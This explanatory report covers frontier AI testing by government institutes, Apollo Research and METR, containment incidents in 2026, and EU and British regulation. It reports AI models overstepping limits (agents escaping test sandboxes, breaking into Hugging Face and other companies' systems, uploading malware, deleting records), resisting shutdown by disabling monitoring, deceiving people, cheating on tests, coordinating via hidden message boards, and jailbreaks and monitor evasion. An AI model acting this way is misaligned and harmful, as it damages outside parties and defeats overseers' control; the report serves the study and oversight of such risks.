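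The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released that December. They examined both models' abilities in biology, cyberattack and software development, and also tested Claude's safeguards. Claude solved 32.5% of 40 public cyber challenges and o1 solved 45%, while the best model used for comparison solved 35%. Publicly available jailbreaks got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most of the American institute's attempts. The institutes called their results preliminary because they had limited time and resources, and they did not judge whether either model was safe to release.

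Both institutes changed their names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, focusing on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and no longer on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new mission was to be the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing, look for national security risks, and assess models from rival countries. It published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that September. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

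The British institute had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. Its cyber tests now include long simulated attacks. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the network, so the result doesn't show how the model would do against a company watching for intruders. In July 2026 one of the institute's tests led to an incident outside the test environment.

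The institutes' findings have led developers to change their safeguards. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT agent that an attacker could combine to take control of a user's session, with a success rate of about 50%. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Anthropic restructured part of its safeguards after the institutes found a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of request. There is much less evidence that the institutes have affected release dates. They cannot order a delay under a voluntary agreement, and the best-documented delay, Astra's, followed OpenAI's own tests.

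### Apollo Research and other private testers

Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, mainly tests whether models scheme, or secretly pursue their own aims. In one test before o1's release, Apollo gave the model a goal, urged it to pursue that goal at all costs, and let it discover that it was about to be shut down. The model tried to disable a monitoring system about 5% of the time. Because Apollo deliberately created conditions that encouraged this behavior, the result shows that o1 was capable of it but not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

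Apollo came closest to opposing a release in 2025, when it tested an early version of Claude Opus 4. The model deceived people so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even inside the company. Anthropic had seen related problems in its own tests and attributed them largely to the model being too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever set it up. Anthropic changed the training and released a later version. Apollo's advice may have contributed to the change, but Anthropic relied on its own tests to conclude that it had largely solved the problem.

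Private firms do some of this work too. Irregular, which is backed by venture capital, runs cyber tests for OpenAI and Anthropic. In tests described by IT Brief New Zealand, Anthropic's models ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests can go wrong and own no shares in the developer they assess.

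### How METR's work changed

METR became independent in December 2023 and at first continued to test mainly what individual models could do. When it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it also gave OpenAI a list of questions about whether METR's measurements could be misleading. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident in its results. METR also used AI to review the model's written reasoning. The review suggested that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, but found many cases of cheating.

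In January 2025, METR argued that testing before release was not an adequate way to manage risk, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it. By November, METR (2025) was planning regular assessments of each company as a whole, focused on loss of control. The assessments would draw on tests of the company's most advanced models, information requested from the company, and evidence of what AI was doing in the world.

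METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial of this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR asked whether AI agents used inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm deliberately. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review private evidence about how they controlled their agents. It also surveyed 349 technical staff and managers about their use of AI at work.

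METR has tested the companies' defences as well as their models. One of its employees spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. Later that year, a METR employee and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. They found new weaknesses in both cases. Such work can be more useful to a developer than a capability score because it identifies weaknesses to fix.

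METR accepts free use of companies' models but took no payment for the Anthropic assessments described below. It raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026.

### What evaluators may see and publish

The terms of access differ widely, even between METR's projects with a single company.

| METR project, 2026 | Access | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
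| Early 2026 assessment of four companies | Internal models, their reasoning, and private evidence | Companies approved the release of private evidence but could not edit the report |
| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1 before release | Ten business days with the model, plus data and answers from Anthropic | Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text |
| October review of Anthropic's case on misalignment | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication |
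| November assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic | Extensive private data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | Anthropic could redact private information, and METR could disclose that it had |

METR (2026) had ten days to review Mythos 5.1, which left little time for new tests. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It ran only a few tests of its own, including an open-ended research task. A reviewer in this position can more easily question the company's reasoning than discover that its data are wrong.

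A company that has the right to censor a review does not always use it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had removed nothing and that their conclusions had not changed. They made minor wording changes and improved part of their method in response to the company's comments. But a veto can influence a reviewer who expects the company to use it, and readers would not normally hear about a review that was never published.

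On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced broader access for evaluators, under which six METR employees would work in its offices with company equipment and internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company cannot veto their conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, responded that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

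Anthropic says it keeps some information private because it could help malicious people or because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Giving outsiders access also creates another place from which information can leak. METR (2026) explained in February that it sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, ranging from public information to information that only a few people can see. Attackers stole one of its keys for using public models in 2026 and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive in either incident.

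### METR's assessments of Anthropic

METR's disagreement with Anthropic about automated research began with the company's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR thought had too few participants, overly broad questions and a framing that could affect the answers. The company had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

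METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It was persuaded by evidence that appeared after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field of research.

For the next report, METR had much better access. It worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It examined data on unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employees' use of AI. It still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

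METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In about a year, they had risen as much as they would have in roughly two years at the earlier rate.

The estimate depended heavily on the method. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers reduced the figure to 1.4. METR said this lower figure could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Most of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work could have been slower. Most of the METR staff involved thought the pace had roughly doubled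 on well-specified tasks, but they would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. That share matters because Anthropic compares its pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. If 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 came from AI, the pace without AI would have been about 1.18 (1 + 0.2 × 0.9), and AI would have multiplied it by about 1.6, short of double. At the top of the confidence interval, 2.8, the same calculation gives slightly more than 2. The index is also only a rough proxy for the progress that Anthropic's threshold describes.

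In its separate review of the August risk report, METR concluded that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but that these models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two conclusions are compatible because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger becomes severe. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said in a comment quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that, from her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, the models appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

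The public and private versions of the August report also differed in emphasis. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one important indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but gave little idea of how close that estimate was to the threshold.

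Anthropic's redactions covered most of METR's key evidence, including its analysis of what might slow further acceleration. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to combine it. Readers can therefore compare METR's judgement with the company's, but cannot weigh much of the evidence themselves.

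METR published both documents on 5 November, after Anthropic had warned investors that it might soon meet the threshold but before the company disclosed that it had done so. METR's work may have influenced the decision, but the dates alone don't show that it did.

### How independent the testers are

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR's ties to the company are too close. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with staff from some of those companies. Gyges compared this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have a conflict of interest.

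People also move between testers and developers. Paul Christiano, who helped devise the first frameworks, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, later joined Anthropic. These moves bring scarce expertise to the organisations that need it, but testers who may want a job at a developer have a reason not to offend it.

METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it simply approves what Anthropic writes. It publicly called the February evidence inadequate, and in November it questioned whether the company had already crossed its threshold. But both times it accepted that the risk of catastrophe was low, so these reviews don't show what would happen if METR judged a model too dangerous to use.

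Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The evaluators have similar access but not similar authority, because a bank supervisor acts for a regulator with legal powers. METR can publish a warning or end its work with the company, but it cannot stop a release. METR staff have tried to dispel the idea that they officially oversee AI companies.

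In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, argues that the debate puts too much weight on verification. She says companies' claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. She would rather have evaluators investigate the main questions themselves and publish as much evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy methods that work, scientists outside the industry could challenge the conclusions, and everyone could see which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the company.

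The November assessment shows how hard this is, because some of the information that explains an acceleration in AI research could also help a competitor reproduce it. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them in order to get the assessment at all. He also supported a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the full evidence without giving it to the company's rivals.

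## Risks during testing and internal use

The early frameworks put many of their checks just before release. Carmakers and drug companies also test before they sell, because the main danger is to the customer. METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that this comparison doesn't fit powerful AI models, which can harm people who never use them, even while only the developer has access.

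### Warnings in 2025

METR had three dangers in mind: theft of the model's weights, secret misuse by employees, and the model pursuing goals nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company. Tests just before release do little to prevent theft, and they come too late for the other two dangers if staff are already using the model. Theft is also the hardest danger to remove. A company can stop customers from misusing a model by withdrawing it, but the weights can still be stolen even if the company stops training the model.

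METR pointed out that laboratories working with dangerous pathogens must take precautions long before anyone puts their work to use. It wanted AI companies to forecast what their next models could do, and at least to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also asked them to monitor that use, publish how they make such decisions and protect whistleblowers better.

Apollo Research made a similar case that April in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). It expected companies to use their most advanced systems internally first. A company might let a misaligned system do AI research, or might itself gather great power without outsiders noticing. One of its five recommendations was to test models before internal use.

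METR did not base its argument on an actual incident, but by August 2026 three developers and the British government's testing institute had each reported at least one.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a benchmark of very difficult hacking tasks, on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it had never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI left out the safeguards that protect its public products so that it could measure the models' full ability. The test computers had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared service for installing software. Agents found previously unknown flaws in that service, used it to get onto the internet, and left messages there for one another.

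Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI, they obtained passwords and other credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code. They also used accounts on four other services. On 19 July agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test was scored. They already knew how to produce the answers but believed the scoring program would also check whether they had used the intended method. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have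 improved their scores.

Impossible tasks made this behavior more likely. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked.

OpenAI disclosed the incident quickly once it understood what had happened. Hugging Face had announced a break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. An alarm went off in OpenAI's network on 19 July, and staff connected the two events the next day. The company made the incident public on 21 July, and a full technical report followed on 26 August.

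But OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents overloaded the software service, and it failed. OpenAI repaired the service, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents found another way out the next day.

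The outside investigation does not explain why OpenAI missed these signs. Three researchers spent six days at the company, and the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's response and planned remedies. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted in the text.

### Claude in other companies' systems

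OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, nine days later, Anthropic reported three incidents from about 141,000 test transcripts. In August it found a fourth in transcripts that its first search had missed. That incident happened in January, about eight months before Anthropic disclosed it in September. A search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

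The same outside company had built all four cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions said that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The instructions also did not say which systems Claude was allowed to attack. Anthropic reports that:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library that programmers use. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
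- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it realised they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic first described the three July cases as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. After further study, the company concluded that the models had also been reckless and had misread evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

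The British institute's incident is harder to blame on a configuration mistake. The institute ran the test itself in July and deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, again without cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported the incident on 4 August and said it had caused no harm. The institute found in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make an attack less likely.

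In early August, Meta disclosed a similar problem in which a model in development had hacked an outside system, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news story on US Representative Ted Lieu's website. An independent testing company had set up the test incorrectly and left the model with internet access.

### When the test itself is dangerous

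Under most frameworks, a company first measures what a model can do and then decides what precautions to take. This order fails when the measurement itself is dangerous. OpenAI ran ExploitGym to find out how good its models were at hacking, but it already needed a reasonable estimate of their ability to run the test safely. As the company has admitted, its estimate was too low, and it left the prototype unmonitored.

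A company can deal with this by forecasting a model's abilities, as METR recommended, or by treating every new model as dangerous until tests show otherwise. The second approach costs more but does not depend on a good forecast.

OpenAI also planned to keep the prototype inside the company. Its framework requires safeguards for a High model only before deployment, so a model it never plans to deploy may never have to meet that requirement.

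Underestimating the model's capabilities is only part of the explanation. The team that saw an agent on the internet in May could tell that it had broken a rule without knowing how capable the model was. But OpenAI lacked a reliable way to get that observation to the people who could stop the tests. A framework of thresholds and scheduled evaluations does not provide one by itself.

Anthropic's pre-release audits, which tested how its models tend to behave, had not revealed misbehavior this severe either. They had never included a hacking exercise with conflicting evidence about whether the targets were real and no way to succeed within its limits. Anthropic has since added one. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted this way only after correctly stating that the situation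 was simulated, so their results are a poor guide to what they would do in the real world.

Capability tests can also be riskier than ordinary use because testers remove safeguards. After the incident, OpenAI found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

### Changes since July

OpenAI has extended its monitoring and plans to test for misalignment throughout development, including in models that only its own staff use. It is also writing rules on which kinds of behavior staff must report, who must respond, and who can stop or restart a run. It is building tools to shut evaluations down quickly, even when nobody answers an alert.

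OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the monitors may do less well against behavior that nobody has seen before.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. For most evaluations, it had checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It now runs a classifier that blocks escape attempts as they happen, ends the task and alerts a person.

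It has also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models without full cyber safeguards to follow new rules. The test environment should have no internet access by default, and the tester should verify this before each evaluation. The model should try to escape under close supervision before the real test, so that people can find and fix weaknesses. Testers should confirm that each task has a solution, and they should tell the model not to use the internet instead of telling it that it has no access, because the instruction still applies if somebody makes a mistake in the set-up.

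Monitoring also has limits. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run ends. They would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's persuasive argument that it was in a simulation. The live classifiers reliably caught the same behavior.

Reviews of internal use have developed more slowly. Google DeepMind's safety reviews and Anthropic's risk reports cover only some internal models. The research model in Anthropic's incident might not have qualified for a risk report, since it was only about as capable as Mythos 5. The reports inform outsiders, but they don't require staff to wait before using a model. By October, the British institute also believed that risks now emerge during development.

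The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own findings. Anthropic has agreed to a METR investigation of at least eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. This should allow a fuller inquiry than the six days at OpenAI.

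### The cost of earlier checks

Both companies slowed some of their research to make these changes. OpenAI paused some training and accepted a lasting increase in computing costs for monitoring. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, according to experts, the computing used to investigate the break-in alone probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

Anthropic temporarily stopped outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, which also reduced independent scrutiny during the pause. It paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks it trains models on, for several weeks. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had said in mid-August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. It was evidently willing to stop some kinds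 of work without pausing a whole model.

Anthropic took some of its most disruptive measures before the incidents. In April it stopped all changes to its main training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them, including tasks that were broken or rewarded cheating. Separately, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Anthropic thinks the work on training may have prevented worse incidents. It cites an experiment in which it deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly.

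METR asked for tests before widespread internal use, not before every experiment. Fully evaluating every experimental model, including trials with human volunteers, would be far more expensive. Companies can isolate every version and monitor it automatically from the start, and reserve the slow studies for models that many people will use.

Those slower studies still matter, because internal use reveals little about misuse by the public. In a hypothetical example, if one person in a million would try to make a biological weapon with a model's help, a company with 5,000 employees would probably have no such person on its staff, but a service with 500 million users would have about 500. METR acknowledged in 2025 that testing before release is probably necessary, since it can prevent harms such as customers using a model for cybercrime or the mass spread of knowledge about weapons. METR did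 not want companies to replace this testing with earlier checks.

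## Rules in the European Union, Britain and East Asia

METR hoped in 2023 that voluntary frameworks would serve as practice for regulation. The European Union has since written most parts of these frameworks into its rules for the most advanced models. Britain hosted the first AI safety summit and set up the first government testing institute, but it has no law on frontier models. South Korea and China regulate AI in other ways.

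| Place | Main rules | What brings a model under them | Capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, with a voluntary Code of Practice | More than 10^25 training operations, or a decision by the European Commission | Yes, under the Code, but each developer sets its own |
| Britain | No law on frontier models | Not applicable | No |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 training operations, plus other conditions | No |
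| China | Binding rules for public AI services, and a voluntary governance framework | Offering a service to the public | No |

### How the EU identifies the models

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It imposes some duties on every developer of a general-purpose model, and *Article 55* adds more for models that pose "systemic risk". The accompanying definition limits systemic risk to risks that are specific to the most capable models and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition covers a broader range of risks than most company frameworks do.

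According to the law firm Steptoe, a model can get this status in two ways. It qualifies if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel.

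A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts. For each token of text, training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers), about two to make a prediction and four to learn from the result. The total is therefore about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A model with 300 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^25 operations, nearly three times the threshold.

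The count includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, but not the computing power a model uses later to answer questions. It can therefore miss a model that becomes much more capable when given longer to reason, or catch a large model with mediocre abilities. To correct such mistakes, the Act lets the Commission designate a smaller model and lets a developer argue that its large model is an exception.

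Training compute is a poor measure of danger, but here it only determines which models need closer study. A company can calculate it early, and it leaves little room for interpretation, unlike a written description of a dangerous ability.

### From legal duties to a code

Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing;
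- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

These duties leave a lot open, such as which tests to run and how much risk is too much. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, gives the details. Its Safety and Security chapter was drafted by independent experts, including Markus Anderljung, a lead author of the 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025).

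Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show this another way. The European Commission notes that the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

### One model from notice to release

Suppose a company that has signed the Code plans to train the 300-billion-parameter model described above. It knows beforehand that training will take more than 10^25 operations, so it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning this.

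Within four weeks of the notice, and at least two weeks before release, the company must adopt a safety framework that covers the model. The framework sets out the company's risk tiers (the Code's version of capability thresholds) and the safeguards each tier requires. The company must also estimate when it will first have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It sends an unredacted copy of the framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

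During training, the company runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, for example after using a certain amount of computing power or before giving more staff access to the model. It carries out the full assessment before release. The company must consider four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks, including threats to fundamental rights.

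Testers must try to draw out the model's full ability, and the company must normally also bring in independent external evaluators. The company doesn't need external evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty.

If the tests suggest that the model has reached a risk tier for biological weapons, the company adds filters and assesses the risk again. It must leave a safety margin, and it may proceed only if it judges every systemic risk acceptable. Otherwise it must reduce the risk, restrict the model or keep it off the market.

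A company must give the AI Office a model report by the day it releases the model. The report describes the model, the tests and the safeguards, and explains why the company considers the risk acceptable. The Office can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The company does not need the Office's approval, so it can release the model before an official has read the report.

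After release, the company must watch for new dangers, give some independent researchers free access to the model, and normally update the report every six months while the model is among the company's most capable. The deadline for a first incident report is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of the model's weights), ten for a death, and fifteen for serious injury or damage to property.

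### What the Code took from companies

Many of the Code's safety measures resemble the frameworks that companies had already written. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, compared the Code's third draft with documents from more than a dozen companies. For most of the draft's safety measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. A relevant passage doesn't prove that a company did what the measure required, but the Code's method clearly has precedents in company policies, including thresholds, tests during training, elicitation and protection of the weights.

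Companies previously decided for themselves whether to invite outside testers, which incidents to disclose and what to redact. The Code requires them to invite outside testers and disclose incidents, and it gives the AI Office access to unredacted material. It also requires them to address manipulation, although OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion under its framework three months earlier. The Code has no exception that lets a company lower its standards because a rival has done so.

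Companies still make the most important judgement themselves, since each defines its own tiers and decides how much risk is acceptable. Simeon Campos, one of Stelling's co-authors, complained in 2023 that Anthropic's policy did not say what probability of disaster was acceptable. The Code doesn't either, but it requires companies to explain their criteria to an authority that can challenge them, which no voluntary framework did.

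The public sees much less than the AI Office. A company has to publish only summaries of its framework and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute found that the French developer Mistral had no framework, but Mistral signed the Code and may still have given the Office documents that it didn't publish.

Another gap is that the Act applies to models that companies place on the EU market and largely exempts research and development before that point. The Code extends assessment back into training for a model that will be sold. A prototype that stays in the laboratory, like the one involved in the Hugging Face break-in, may fall outside both.

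### Signatories and enforcement

The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, when its powers began on schedule. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August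 2027 to comply.

The EU delayed other parts of the Act, which concern how people use AI rather than how capable a model is. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), a set of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for certain high-risk uses until December 2027, and for high-risk systems built into regulated products until August 2028.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Its author, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU, had found the Office very cooperative during the first year and took the requests to mean that it now expected companies to be ready. The Office has also opened channels for complaints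 and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

The Hugging Face break-in happened just before these powers began. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. He also urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai.

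The timing doesn't show that OpenAI broke the reporting rule. If the break-in counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the company had five days under the Code to report it after learning that its models were involved, and OpenAI made the incident public after one day. But the deadline starts only when a company knows what its models have done, and OpenAI had taken a week to find out. The rule therefore can't ensure prompt reporting when a company monitors its models poorly.

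### Britain's missing law

The Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to introduce binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models. More than two years later, no such law exists. *Guardrails for growth*, a report published on 18 November 2026 by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, argues that the AI Security Institute cannot take the place of one. The institute relies on companies' goodwill, even to learn of incidents, and nobody has to act if it disagrees with a company about safety.

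The committee identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements:

- no definition of which harms and risks are acceptable;
- no legal power to obtain access to models;
- no independent verification of companies' safety claims;
- too little control over training, internal use and containment;
- no duty to provide evidence of safety before release;
- no duty to report incidents;
- no power to restrict or halt deployment;
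- too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open weights;
- inadequate rules on liability and compensation;
- too little protection for whistleblowers.

EU law deals with most of these at least in part. The committee goes further in its concern with internal use, since the EU's main duties depend on a model reaching the market. It also wants government, accountable to Parliament, to decide what risks society should accept, which the EU's Code leaves largely to companies.

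The committee makes recommendations on every gap and thinks Britain may need five approaches together: targeted laws against known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for using models to cause harm, and an international convention on AI safety. It calls on the government to explain how its present and future laws will fit together. Two months earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had called the existing law "patchy and confused" and noted that no single body coordinates it.

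### The British government's position

In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a bill banning superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government replied that this was not the right approach. The government did not rule out other laws. In a letter of 23 September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

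In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) accepted that Britain could not rely solely on companies to assess their own risks. He announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, and said the government would consider using its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services. A week later the government tabled an amendment to the bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent them from happening again, and later regulations will set out the details.

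The amendment could reach further than this suggests. Smith (2026), in the critical opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and penalise those that refused. A developer might come under the law because an energy company or data centre used its model, regardless of what the model can do or how much computing power went into it.

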